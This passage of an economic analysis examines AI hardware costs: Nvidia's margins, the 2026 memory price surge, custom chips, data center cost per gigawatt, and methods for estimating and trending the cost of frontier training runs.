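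High-bandwidth memory accounted for about $20 billion of the $30 billion increase in annual component spending. Memory's share of component costs rose from 52% in the first quarter of 2024 to 63% in the last quarter of 2025, while packaging fell from 19% to 15% and the processor stayed at 13% to 14%. If only the cost of memory is uncertain, its share was between 48% and 56% at the start and between 60% and 67% at the end. The ranges overlap if every component's cost is off by as much as possible in the least favorable direction, so the rise in memory's share is likely but not certain.

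The buyer of an Nvidia chip can pay two large markups, Nvidia's and the memory maker's. SK Hynix's operating margin reached 72% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Advisor Perspectives' *AI's Big Guns Have a Serious Inflation Problem*, a reprinted Bloomberg column. Suppose that a chip has a 75% gross margin, that memory makes up 63% of its production cost, and that the memory maker has a 72% operating margin. Of each dollar the buyer pays, Nvidia keeps 75 cents before its own running costs, and the memory maker keeps 11 of the 16 cents it receives. The other 14 cents covers the memory maker's costs and the rest of the chip's production. SK Hynix's margin is for all of its products, so its margin on this type of memory may differ.

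### The price increases of 2026

In August 2026, Bloomberg reported that prices of servers containing Nvidia's AI chips would rise by more than 15% in many cases. The companies that build these servers for Microsoft, Google, Oracle and others had told customers to expect increases on systems shipped from early 2027, according to *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (Ford and King, 2026). The size of the increase depended on the chip generation and the amount of memory. The report relied on unnamed sources, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

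Four days later, on Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), chief financial officer Colette Kress confirmed that price increases would take effect in the first quarter of the next fiscal year, which begins in February 2027. She blamed "extreme pricing conditions in memory" and predicted that the gross margin would settle at 72% to 73% that year. She didn't say how large the increases were. When an analyst asked how much of Nvidia's predicted 70% revenue growth would come from higher prices, chief executive Jensen Huang talked about demand and didn't give a figure. The 15% figure therefore still rests on Bloomberg's sources.

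Kress's margin forecast gives a rough check on whether Nvidia is only passing on its costs. Take a product that sells for $100 at a 75% margin, so that it costs $25 to make:

| | Cost | Price | Gross profit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $25 | $100 | $75 | 75% |
| Cost rises $15, price rises $15 | $40 | $115 | $75 | 65% |
| Price rises $15, margin settles at 72.5% | $32 | $115 | $83 | 72.5% |
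| Nvidia passes on only the extra cost, margin settles at 72.5% | $28 | $103 | $75 | 72.5% |

If Nvidia raised its own prices by 15% only to cover higher costs, its margin would fall to 65%, far below the forecast. Either its own average increase is much smaller, perhaps 3% or 4%, or it is also adding a markup to the more expensive memory and will earn more per system than before. Its own increase could be smaller because the reported 15% applies to complete servers, whose builders may buy other expensive memory themselves. A change in the mix of products could also affect the margin. A lower percentage margin doesn't necessarily mean that Nvidia is making less profit on each chip.

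A 15% price increase would delay a developer growing fivefold a year by about one month. It would matter more for interpreting Nvidia's sales, because if every product cost 15% more, 70% revenue growth would mean only 48% growth in the volume sold.

These increases can't have affected compute per dollar in 2026, because they hadn't taken effect. But server prices had already risen for other reasons. *Why GPU Server Prices Are Unpredictable* (Liu, The Information) attributes a rapid rise to shortages of memory and other components, and reports that many cloud providers responded by charging AI developers more.

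### Ways around the margin

Google and Amazon avoid Nvidia's margin by designing their own chips and paying partners to make them. According to Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2 supplied about 18% of the compute sold in 2025 for 7% of the spending.

| Chip, at the price its first owner pays | Compute per dollar (H100 in 2025 = 1) |
|---|---|
| GB200 | 1.8 |
| GB300 | 2.3 |
| Trainium2 | 4.4 |
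| TPU v6e | 5.9 |

Nvidia's margin is large enough to explain the whole gap. If that margin is 75%, a GB200 sold at production cost would score about 7.0, above both custom chips. Nvidia would have to cut its margin to about 38% to match Trainium2 and to about 16% to match the TPU v6e. Google and Amazon therefore save mainly by avoiding Nvidia's markup, and their chips need not be cheaper to manufacture for the same compute. The comparison slightly disadvantages the custom chips because their prices still include a partner's profit, but it also favors them by leaving out what Google and Amazon spend on design.

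Amazon expects Trainium to save it tens of billions of dollars a year, according to Advisor Perspectives. In 2025, the same amount of compute from GB200s or GB300s would have cost Amazon about $4 billion to $7 billion more than it paid for its Trainium2 chips. At those prices, Amazon would have to use at least three times as much Trainium compute to save $20 billion a year, before subtracting its development costs.

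Developers who rent such chips benefit less because the owner adds its own margin. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed multibillion-dollar contracts for Trainium, but customers had already bought or reserved most of the near-term supply by May 2026.

Google and its partner Broadcom have recently begun to sell TPUs directly to outside customers, though Epoch AI's data don't yet include these sales. There is no reason to expect Google to sell at cost while chips are scarce. It pays about $4,100 for a TPU v6e. If it charged about $10,000, it would earn a 60% margin, and buyers would get the same compute per dollar spent on chips as they get from a GB300.

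AMD is another alternative, but it also sells to outside customers at a margin. Buying from AMD saves money only if that margin is smaller than Nvidia's or if AMD's chips cost less to make for the same performance. At equal production costs, a supplier with a 50% margin would charge half as much as one with a 75% margin.

Huang responds to such competition by arguing that most custom chips are for running finished models in one cloud or service, while customers can use Nvidia's chips for every stage of AI development and in any cloud. On the August call he predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would remain customers for a long time, even though both were designing their own chips. He has an interest in saying so, but flexibility is valuable to a buyer who may want to switch a cluster from training to serving customers, or rent it to someone else. The price-performance figures don't measure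 that value.

Custom chips also need memory from the same three companies, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, so a buyer that designs its own chip avoids Nvidia's markup but still pays the memory makers' markup. Ford and King conclude that the big buyers' ability to rely less on Nvidia will depend partly on how much memory they can get.

### What the margin pays for

Nvidia pays for research, software and administration out of its gross profit, so it doesn't keep all of it. Nvidia's defenders can argue that buyers get some of the money back as faster chips. Each new generation has been much faster than the last, and software is a large part of why Nvidia's chips are useful for so many tasks.

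But research costs have grown much more slowly than profit. Nvidia spent $5.3 billion on research and development in the year to January 2022, or 30% of its gross profit. Two years later it spent $8.7 billion, or 20%. In the quarter to October 2026, all of its operating expenses came to $9.2 billion, about 11% of gross profit, and it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders. At the same sales volume, Nvidia could have covered those expenses with prices at a third of their actual level, which would have given it a gross margin of about 24%. The prospect of profits much larger than the research budget may still motivate research.

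Supply is the better argument for the margin, because Nvidia has to order components long before it sells the chips. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $50.3 billion in October 2025 to $95.2 billion in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026). They then rose from $119 billion in April to $279 billion in July, mainly for memory (Nvidia, *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*). By November, Nvidia's commitments to suppliers and customers together had reached $540 billion (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*).

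Of the $279 billion, $92 billion was due within about six months, more than the $56.6 billion Nvidia held in cash and marketable debt securities. The company has to pay most of the total from sales, and if demand collapsed, its inventory losses would be much larger than in 2022. A high margin makes that risk easier to bear, because at a 75% margin, prices can fall by three-quarters before Nvidia sells its products for less than they cost.

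Orders of this size can increase output by leading memory makers to build new factories, or they can give Nvidia a larger share of existing output, leaving less for AMD, Google and Amazon. Kress said Nvidia was working with all three memory suppliers to expand capacity, but she expected supply to limit sales through at least January 2028. So far there is better evidence that the commitments protect Nvidia's own supply than that they increase total supply.

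Some of the money also goes back to the buyers. Nvidia has invested nearly $50 billion in frontier AI developers, and in August 2026 it agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion in connection with a data center campus in Ohio that OpenAI will lease. Kress acknowledged that some would call this circular financing, but argued that the developers' growth justified it. The investments and guarantees let developers buy more chips than they could otherwise afford, but don't change how much compute they get per dollar.

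## Memory, buildings and power: the rising cost of a cluster

Chips do useful work only as part of a cluster, a large group of chips wired together to share a task. The chips sit in servers alongside ordinary processors (CPUs), memory and storage. Cables and switches connect the servers, and a building supplies them with electricity and carries away their heat. The price of a chip doesn't include most of this equipment, or the building.

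### What a gigawatt costs

Companies usually describe the size of an AI data center by its power. According to the *Methodology* for Epoch AI's data center database, a site costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, the most its servers and network can draw. The servers and network account for $26 billion of this, and the building, land and utility works for $12 billion.

OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, gives an idea of how much of the $26 billion goes to AI chips. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) describes buildings that each hold about 50,000 GB200 chips and draw 103 megawatts. At that rate, a gigawatt would power about 485,000 chips, which would cost $18 billion at $37,000 each.

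| Part of the cluster | Cost per gigawatt of IT power | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, with the memory beside them | about $18 billion | 47% |
| Rest of the servers, and the network | about $8 billion | 21% |
| Building, cooling, land and power connection | $12 billion | 32% |
| Total | $38 billion | 100% |

The split between the first two rows is rough, because Epoch AI estimated the chip price and the server budget separately. Bernstein Research estimated $35 billion per gigawatt, with 39% of it ($13.7 billion) for GPUs, according to the blog Techflie (2025). Epoch AI's and Bernstein's estimates agree fairly well if Bernstein's gigawatt includes the power for cooling, since a site usually needs 1.2 to 1.4 gigawatts in total for each gigawatt of IT power.

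Costs can seem to change when only the units have. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gave a cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, which leaves out some of the other IT equipment. That seems 16% higher than the current figure, which is per gigawatt of IT power. Epoch AI now assumes that IT power is 1.14 times server power, so the older figure converts to $38.6 billion per gigawatt of IT power.

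Since chips make up about half the cost of a cluster, a 10% increase in their price makes it only about 5% more expensive. This also limits how much a buyer can save by avoiding Nvidia. If the chip seller took a margin of around 50%, the same capital would buy nearly 19% more racks, according to a Bernstein estimate in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*.

### Buildings, electricity and delay

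Epoch AI also estimates that a one-gigawatt site filled with GB200s costs the hyperscaler that owns it about $8.5 billion a year. It converts purchase prices into annual costs by counting 24% of the price of servers and networks and 13% of the price of the building each year, which covers wear and the return that investors expect. That comes to $6.2 billion a year for the $26 billion of servers and networks above, and $1.6 billion for the $12 billion building.

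Electricity adds only about $0.6 billion a year, at 8.3 cents per kilowatt-hour and an average draw of 71% of capacity. Bernstein estimates $1.3 billion, but assumes a price of 15 cents and a site running at full power all year. The annual cost depends far more on how long the servers last. It is about $13 billion if they last three years and about $7 billion if they last seven.

A new site costs its owner $8.5 billion a year, or about $0.78 per hour for each H100-equivalent. In December 2026, customers renting B200s paid at least $2.60 an hour for the same computing speed. Idle time and ordinary profit explain part of the gap, but the gap is also a rough indication of how far scarcity had pushed rents above costs.

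Power affects the cost of compute mainly through delay. If a finished site full of chips had to wait a month for electricity, its owner would lose about $650 million in capital costs, more than a year's electricity bill in Epoch AI's model. Builders therefore have good reason to pay extra for speed. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), at least three of the seven US sites in OpenAI's Stargate project will use on-site gas plants to avoid the queue for a grid connection, which probably makes those sites more expensive. Epoch AI's cost model assumes grid power, so it excludes this expense.

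Spending more can't always get equipment delivered sooner. Large electrical transformers take about 128 weeks to arrive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Skyrocketing component prices push Big Tech capex to record $725 billion* (2026). Server makers also face delays for much cheaper parts. TrendForce cut its forecast for growth in server shipments from 20% to 13% because the chips that manage power and monitor servers were taking 35 to 40 weeks to deliver.

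Buildings do not appear to be taking a growing share of Microsoft's capex. About a third of its capex in the first half of 2026 went to long-lived assets, mostly data centers, close to the 32% in Epoch AI's breakdown. In the three months to September, the share fell to a quarter of the $45.2 billion total, according to AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*. Three months of data is weak evidence because a large lease enters the accounts all at once, and part of the shift came from higher memory prices, which made equipment more expensive.

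### How fast cluster costs have grown

The best long record is in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, by Pilz, Sanders and colleagues. They searched company announcements, rankings and news reports for AI supercomputers, meaning clusters on a single campus that could train large models and had at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time. They found about 500 that started running between 2019 and early 2025, and fitted trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started.

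| Leading systems, 2019–2025 | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on 16-bit numbers | 2.5 times | 2.4–2.7 |
| Number of chips | 1.6 times | 1.5–1.8 |
| Speed per chip | 1.6 times | 1.5–1.7 |
| Hardware cost, after inflation | 1.9 times | 1.8–2.1 |
| Power | 2.0 times | 1.6–2.2 |
| Speed per watt | 1.34 times | 1.25–1.43 |

Compute per dollar improved by about 32% a year (the growth in speed divided by the growth in cost), which is at the lower end of the historical range for chips. The speed of company-owned systems grew 2.7-fold a year, compared with 1.9-fold for public ones.

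These trends can't show whether clusters became more expensive relative to their chips. Few owners publish their costs, so Pilz and colleagues usually estimated them:

hardware cost = number of chips × price per chip × 1.64 × 1.23 × 0.85

The first factor covers the rest of the server, the second the network between servers, and the third a 15% discount for large buyers. Together they bring the estimated hardware cost to $1.71 for each dollar of chips. Because the factors are the same for every system and year, compute per dollar improves exactly as fast for the estimated systems as for their chips. The server factor is based on three older Nvidia chips, the most recent of which is the A100. The team expects 90% of its estimates to be within a factor of three of the true cost.

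The GB200 figures above imply a smaller overhead, with $1.44 of servers and network for each dollar of chips. The methods differ too much for this comparison to prove that the overhead has shrunk, but it gives no evidence that the overhead was growing before memory prices rose sharply.

Spending on the largest site has grown faster since the study ended. The study's leading system was xAI's Colossus 1, which had cost about $5.3 billion by September 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026). Epoch AI reports that Colossus 2 has since reached 1,246 megawatts of IT power, which comes to about $47 billion at $38 billion per gigawatt. The cost of the largest site has therefore grown about 2.7-fold a year, more slowly than its computing power. Part of the difference from the study's 1.9-fold comes from tracking only the largest site at each date, and the newer figures also include buildings.

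### Cost per H100-equivalent

In 2019 the leading AI supercomputer was Summit, a US government machine with 27,648 Nvidia V100 chips. Its hardware cost about $200 million in 2025 dollars. In March 2025 Colossus 1 had 200,000 chips and was more than 50 times as fast on 16-bit numbers, so Summit had the speed of fewer than 4,000 H100s. Summit's hardware therefore cost at least $50,000 per H100-equivalent, even though the laboratory that ran it reportedly got the GPUs at close to half price.

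Companies' clusters from 2022 and 2023 have no comparable public record, but the study's formula gives a rough hardware cost for them. The table compares these costs with those of three later sites, including Colossus 2 in mid-2026, when Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) put its cost at $35.8 billion. For these three sites, the hardware column shows 26/38 of the total cost.

| Cluster | Date | H100-equivalents | Total cost | Hardware per H100-equivalent | Total per H100-equivalent |
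|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical A100 cluster | 2022 to early 2023 | – | – | $64,000 | – |
| Typical H100 cluster | 2023 | – | – | $51,000 | – |
| Colossus 1 | September 2024 | 100,000 | $5.3 billion | $36,000 | $53,000 |
| Colossus 2 | mid-2026 | 1,112,000 | $35.8 billion | $22,000 | $32,200 |
| Stargate Abilene | November 2026 | 1,019,000 | $31.2 billion | $21,000 | $30,600 |

The total cost of an H100-equivalent fell by 42% in the 26 months between Colossus 1 and Abilene. Compute per dollar rose 1.7-fold, or about 29% a year, slightly less than the usual rate for chips.

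The drop from $51,000 to $36,000 between the two H100 rows comes mostly from a change of method. With an H100 at $28,000, the formula would give $48,000 per chip for Colossus 1. The study put the hardware of the 200,000-chip version at $7 billion, or $35,000 per chip. The formula would give that figure only if each chip cost about $20,000. Epoch AI's data center estimates imply almost the same total, $7.2 billion. A buyer of that size may well have got a large discount, but nobody outside the company knows.

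A more basic problem is that Epoch AI uses the same $38 billion per gigawatt for every site, whatever its chips or opening date. It justifies this by noting that chip cost per watt has barely changed, and the study's growth rates for cost and power are nearly equal, at 1.9 and 2.0. But using one figure means the whole improvement from Colossus 1 to Abilene comes from chips that do more per watt. Colossus 1 needed 1.39 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, and Abilene needs 0.81.

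These site costs can't reflect price changes, including the surge in memory prices, but they still seem roughly right for 2026. Analysts estimate that a 72-chip GB300 rack costs about $4 million, or $56,000 per chip, while Epoch AI's rate works out to about $59,000 per chip at Colossus 2 for servers and network together.

### The memory price surge

A cluster uses high-bandwidth memory beside its AI chips, ordinary memory (DRAM) in its servers and flash memory (NAND) for storage. DRAM contract prices rose about 95% in the first quarter of 2026, and TrendForce projected another 58% to 63% in the second, according to Tom's Hardware. That would triple the price in six months. TrendForce expected flash prices to rise 70% to 75% in the second quarter.

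In April 2026, Microsoft (2026) told investors that it would spend about $190 billion on capex in the calendar year (its fiscal year ends in June), including about $25 billion from higher component prices. Those increases raised the cost of the plan by about 15%, from $165 billion. Chief financial officer Amy Hood didn't say how much of the $25 billion was for memory, or which earlier prices she was comparing with.

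Three months later, Microsoft (2026) lowered the $190 billion figure to about $175 billion, entirely because of an accounting change. It decided to write off its data centers over 25 years instead of 15, so more of its future leases will count as operating leases, which it doesn't include in capex. Hood said its investment plans were otherwise unchanged.

Meta raised the top of its 2026 range by $10 billion to $145 billion, citing "higher component pricing this year, particularly memory", along with other data center costs. Amazon raised its plan by roughly $20 billion to $220 billion and attributed the increase to memory alone (Chen, 2026, *Amazon lifts 2026 capex to US$220 billion*). On that account, Amazon's extra $20 billion bought no extra hardware. The explanation is convincing because three companies gave it within a few months, while market prices soared, even though a company defending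 a bigger budget may prefer to blame its suppliers.

Analysts at RBC Capital Markets expected the largest hyperscalers' spending on data center memory to rise from $107 billion in 2025 to $237 billion in 2026, according to Briefly's *Big Tech capex growth may be far slower than it looks* (2026), which summarizes a Business Insider article. RBC attributed about $98 billion of the $130 billion increase to higher prices alone.

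Estimates of how much more memory the companies bought depend on how RBC separated price from volume, because part of the spending increase comes from paying higher prices on additional units. If the $98 billion is the extra cost of buying the old volume at the new prices, prices rose 92% and volume rose 16%. If it is the extra cost of buying the new volume at those prices, prices rose 70% and volume rose 30%. The first calculation fits better with the forecasts RBC cited, in which DRAM prices more than double and flash prices rise more than 85%.

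Either way, the hyperscalers would spend 2.2 times as much for at most 30% more memory. The supply model used above for the GPU shortage gives an elasticity between 0.2 and 0.5 for this case, compared with 4 to 5 for AI chips in 2023. This is the clearest case since ChatGPT's release of AI spending going into higher prices.

Much of this memory is outside the AI chips. Epoch AI's component estimates suggest that AI chipmakers worldwide paid only about $30 billion for high-bandwidth memory in 2025. If RBC's $107 billion is roughly right, most of it must have gone to server memory, storage and markups. A series that tracks chip prices would therefore miss a large part of the surge.

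Demand for ordinary servers has risen too, because AI agents run programs and search files on CPUs while the model runs on AI chips. A cluster for agents needs more of these servers than a cluster built only for training. Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, said that data centers had gone from one CPU for every eight GPUs to one for every four, according to Tom's Hardware. Zinsner has an interest in saying so because Intel sells CPUs, but Microsoft now also lists CPUs before GPUs when it describes its purchases.

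### How much hardware the larger budgets bought

In April 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend up to $725 billion that year, 77% more than the $410 billion they had spent in 2025. To find the growth in volume, take out the part of the new budget that only pays for higher prices:

growth in volume = (new budget − price part) ÷ old budget − 1

With RBC's $98 billion as the price part, this gives (725 − 98) ÷ 410 − 1, or 53%.

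| What counts as price | Price part of the $315 billion rise | Growth in volume |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | 77% |
| Microsoft's $25 billion and all of Meta's $10 billion | $35 billion | 68% |
| RBC's estimate for memory | $98 billion | 53% |

Amazon's later increase wouldn't change the second row, because it adds $20 billion to both the budget and the price part. That row is probably too optimistic, since it assumes that Google and Amazon paid nothing extra for the hardware already in their plans. If higher component prices made up the same share of all four budgets as they do of Microsoft's, the price part would be $95 billion, almost exactly RBC's number.

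The match is partly luck, because Microsoft's figure covers all components and RBC made its estimate when people expected the four companies to spend almost $600 billion. RBC also said that memory accounted for about 45% of the growth in capex, which implies total growth of $289 billion. An increase from $410 billion to $600 billion is only $190 billion, so RBC must have included other companies or started from a lower base. If the companies spent their budgets in full, volume most likely grew by between 50% and 60%.

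Volume here means servers, chips and buildings at constant prices, and newer chips provide more compute for the same money. If compute per dollar kept improving at its usual 32% to 41% a year, 53% more volume would provide 2.0 to 2.2 times as much compute as in 2025. Without the price increase, the same budget would have provided 2.3 to 2.5 times as much. The surge made the companies' purchases about 16% more expensive, which cancels five or six months of that improvement.

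Developers with long fixed-price rental contracts don't pay the higher prices until they need more capacity. Hood said in July that Microsoft could reflect higher component costs in the prices of newer contracts, so the increase falls mainly on developers who are expanding.

### Better systems despite dearer memory

Improvements in new hardware have so far outweighed the added cost of memory. The price of all the servers and network equipment at Abilene would have to double for an H100-equivalent there to cost as much as one at Colossus 1. Even a large increase in memory prices wouldn't double that total, because memory is only part of the equipment.

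In April, during the surge, Microsoft said that its own chip, the Maia 200, produced over 30% more tokens per dollar when serving models than the latest hardware in its data centers. Some of the saving presumably comes from avoiding Nvidia's margin.

Microsoft has also gotten more from equipment it already owns. It said in July that its systems were handling four times as much Copilot work as at the start of the year, and that over the previous fiscal year it had nearly halved the time between a GPU's arrival and its first use.

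Memory and storage make up about a third of the $9.1 million that Bernstein estimates an Nvidia Rubin rack costs. If they cost half as much, the rack would cost $7.5 million, and its advantage over a GB300 rack in 8-bit compute per dollar would rise from just over 50% to more than 80%. In 4-bit compute per dollar, the high price of memory cancels nearly all of Rubin's gain over the GB300.

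## The cost of a frontier training run

A developer trains a model on a cluster for a few weeks or months and then uses the same machines for something else, so a run's cost is only part of the cluster's cost. Estimates differ widely because there are several reasonable ways to divide that cost. Cottier and colleagues made the most thorough estimates, covering 41 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten most compute-intensive at its release.

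### Dividing up the cost of a cluster

The main method for estimating the cost of a training run adds the value the hardware loses during the run to the cost of electricity. For GPT-4, applying this method to rounded inputs gives a figure close to the published estimate of $40 million.

Cottier and colleagues start with the price of a chip and multiply it by about 1.64 for the server and 1.23 for the network, the same factors that Pilz and colleagues used for supercomputers. An A100 sold for about $15,000 in 2020, or $30,600 with its share of the other equipment. Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's hardware cost $800 million to buy, enough for about 26,000 A100s at $30,600 each.

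The next step reduces this price for age. Hardware loses value as better chips appear, so the method assumes that it loses 28% a year (0.14 orders of magnitude), the rate implied by the historical improvement in chip price-performance:

value at start of run = purchase price × 10^(−0.14 × years since the chip became available)

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. If the run began three months earlier, A100s had been available for about 1.7 years, so each was worth $17,900 with its share of the equipment. The run's own cost is the further loss of value while it lasts:

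hardware cost of run ≈ value at start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

A chip-hour is one chip working for one hour, 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.32 is 0.14 converted to a continuous rate. Training GPT-4 took about 2.1×10^25 FLOP. At 35% utilization, that is 53 million A100-hours, or 85 days on 26,000 chips. The hardware loses about $35 million in value over that time.

Electricity is the last part:

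energy cost = price per kWh × maximum power per chip × average share of maximum × building overhead × chip-hours

Cottier and colleagues assume that GPUs draw 75% of their maximum power on average, and that cooling and power distribution add 10% at the largest companies' data centers. If each A100 and its share of the server can draw 0.8 kilowatts, and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity to train GPT-4 cost about $3 million, which brings the total to $38 million.

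This method attributes less than 5% of the purchase price to the run. That may seem low for three months' use, but the hardware had already lost about $330 million of its value before training began, which explains most of the gap. The formula counts age from when a chip model became available, even if the developer bought its chips much later. Spreading the purchase price evenly over a working life of two years would put the hardware cost of the same run at $93 million, and a five-year life would put it at $37 million. The choice of depreciation rate matters less. A rate of 0.10 orders of magnitude a year lowers the estimates by 15% on average, and a rate of 0.18 raises them by 10%. The effect is limited because faster depreciation leaves less value at the start but uses up a larger share of it during the run.

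On average, AI chips account for 44% of a run's estimated cost, the rest of the servers for 29%, the network for 17% and energy for 9%. The split between chips, servers and network comes almost entirely from the two fixed multipliers, so it can't show whether any of them became more important over time. The method leaves out buildings, maintenance and training data.

### One run, several prices

Cottier and colleagues also estimated what each run would have cost on rented chips, by multiplying its chip-hours by an hourly rental price. They used the price that the developer's likely cloud provider charged for a three-year commitment, since large customers rarely pay the full hourly price. The rental price includes electricity, the network, the building and the provider's profit. These estimates were on average about twice as high as those from the main method.

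AgentWiki, a secondary source, lists $79 million for GPT-4, or about $1.50 for each of the 53 million A100-hours. This looks like an estimate based on rental prices. The gap between such estimates and amortized cost is much wider for companies that make their own chips. AgentWiki lists $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while Epoch AI estimates an amortized cost of $30 million. Google doesn't pay a cloud company's margin or Nvidia's, so a rental price is a poor measure of what it spent.

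Few developers have published training costs that could show which method is better. Meta's training log for its OPT-175B model lists 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. The rental method gives $1.5 million and the main method $0.7 million, both too low. For BLOOM, a model from an international research project, the final run's share of the budget was about $1.2 million. The rental method's estimate of $2.0 million is too high, and the main method's $0.8 million is too low. Two small models aren't enough to correct the estimates for much larger ones, but they give some reason to think that the main method underestimates costs.

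For four models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, the team also estimated the cost of the whole development, including experiments and staff. For staff costs, they counted the people credited on each model, assumed for most of the models that a typical contributor had spent a fifth of their working time on it, and valued a full-time year at a median of $330,000, including equity. Staff made up 29% to 49% of the total cost. The percentage was highest for Gemini Ultra, which the 941 people Google credited on it help explain.

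| What the figure covers | GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Buying the hardware | $800 million |
| Renting hardware for the final run | about $79 million |
| Value lost in the final run, plus electricity | $40 million |
| Hardware value lost over the whole development | $90 million |
| Whole development, with staff and electricity | about $140–190 million |

The last row assumes that hardware made up 47% to 64% of GPT-4's development cost, the range across the four models. OpenAI's Sam Altman put the cost of training GPT-4 at "more than" $100 million, according to Fortune (2024). That figure fits the last row best, although he may have meant what OpenAI paid to rent Microsoft's hardware.

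Each of these prices is useful for a different question. A startup that wants to compete has to come up with the purchase price or persuade someone else to pay it. The amortized cost is the best measure of what one run uses up, but it is also the least certain. For models trained on GPUs, Cottier and colleagues give a 90% range of 0.3 to 4 times the central estimate, or $12 million to $160 million for GPT-4. Mixing the prices can easily exaggerate growth. Comparing GPT-3's amortized cost of $2 million with the $79 million rent for GPT-4 gives a fortyfold increase, twice the true one.

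### Growth of 2.4-fold or 3.5-fold a year

The amortized cost of frontier runs grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 to 2023, with a 90% interval from 2.0 to 2.9. Rental costs and purchase prices both grew 2.5-fold a year, so the choice of measure hardly affects the growth rate as long as the same one is used throughout. An earlier version of the analysis, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), used up to 45 models and also found 2.4-fold growth.

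Google's chips affect the result more. Nobody could buy them at the time, so the study assumed that each cost Google about $5,000, a compromise between the estimated production cost and the price of a comparable GPU. Among models not trained on Google's chips, training costs grew about threefold a year.

Epoch AI's page on training costs still gives a growth rate of 2.4-fold a year, although its table now runs to July 2025. The November 2026 dashboard gives 3.5-fold a year. Epoch AI doesn't say which models or years the higher figure covers, but shows it beside the fivefold growth in compute for frontier language models since 2020.

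The cost table makes it possible to test whether the different periods explain the gap. These growth rates come from fitting an exponential trend to the table's rounded costs:

| Models in the cost table | Number | Growth in cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| All, 2016 to 2025 | 59 | 2.7-fold |
| All since 2020 | 38 | 4.6-fold |
| Language models since 2020, top five by compute at release | 29 | 3.9-fold |
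| The same without Grok 4 | 28 | 3.6-fold |

Costs have grown much faster since 2020 than over the whole period. In the 2010s, AI companies spent heavily on a few game-playing programs, while language models were still cheap. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero cost an estimated $600,000 in 2017, and OpenAI's GPT-2 only $4,000 in 2019. A trend measured from 2016 therefore starts higher and rises more slowly. The 4.6-fold rate is probably too high, because the wider sample includes two small models from 2020 and 2021 that cost about $4,000 each.

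The 90% interval for the 29 language models is 3.1 to 5.0, which includes 3.5 but not 2.4. Both published rates are therefore reasonable for their own periods, but 3.5-fold is better to use with the fivefold compute trend. The 2.4-fold rate describes an earlier period, with data that end nine months after GPT-4's release.

Epoch AI may instead have derived the 3.5-fold figure from chip performance per dollar, which has improved by roughly 40% to 50% a year. Dividing fivefold compute growth by 1.4 to 1.5 gives 3.3 to 3.6. If Epoch AI calculated the cost trend this way, the 43% annual gain in compute per dollar implied by dividing 5 by 3.5 is an assumption, not a finding.

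Among the 29 language models, compute grew 4.9-fold a year, close to the usual trend, while cost grew 3.9-fold, so FLOP per dollar improved by about 24% a year. The 90% interval of 5% to 46% is compatible with both the historical improvement in chips of 32% to 41% a year and almost no improvement.

### GPT-3, GPT-4 and Grok 4

GPT-4 came out less than four months after ChatGPT and finished training before it, so the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 belongs to the period before the boom and the step from GPT-4 to Grok 4 to the boom itself. Epoch AI has cost estimates for all three, in 2023 dollars:

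| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Amortized cost | FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1×10^23 | $2 million | 1.6×10^17 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1×10^25 | $40 million | 5.3×10^17 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0×10^26 | $500 million | 1.0×10^18 |

There were 2.8 years between the first two releases and 2.3 years between the last two, which gives these growth factors per year:

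| | GPT-3 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Cost | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.55 | 1.32 |

The cost of a frontier training run grew at nearly the same pace in both periods, while the yearly gain in compute per dollar fell from 55% to 32%. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the boom didn't make frontier budgets grow faster, and that training compute grew more slowly because compute per dollar improved more slowly.

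Two pairs of rounded estimates can't establish a trend, however. GPT-3's $2 million could have been $1.5 million to $2.5 million before rounding. Rounding in all three costs means the yearly gain could be 34% to 76% in the first period and 20% to 45% in the second. These ranges overlap even if the estimates have no other errors.

The Grok 4 figure may also be out of date. Malik's *70 Years of AI* reports a maximum training cost of $388 million in Epoch AI's dataset, which is probably another estimate for Grok 4, the most expensive model in the table. This is consistent with Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which uses the same dataset and finds that the cost of the most expensive run has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4. If Grok 4 cost $388 million, costs grew 2.7-fold a year after GPT-4 and FLOP per dollar grew by 47%, so the apparent slowdown nearly disappears.

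The compute figures also have errors. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* gives a margin of error of a factor of three in either direction for its most reliable estimates. Dividing compute by cost to get FLOP per dollar may cancel part of this error if both estimates use the same number of chip-hours, but it doesn't cancel errors in chip prices or utilization.

Training cost grew about threefold a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4, compared with 3.9-fold a year in the trend for all 29 language models. GPT-3 cost about 18 times as much as the trend implies for May 2020, while Grok 4 cost four times as much as the trend implies for its release date. Growth measured from GPT-3 looks slower because OpenAI was willing to spend far more than its competitors early on.

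### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

A run's compute can be broken down without using any dollar figures:

compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilization × training time
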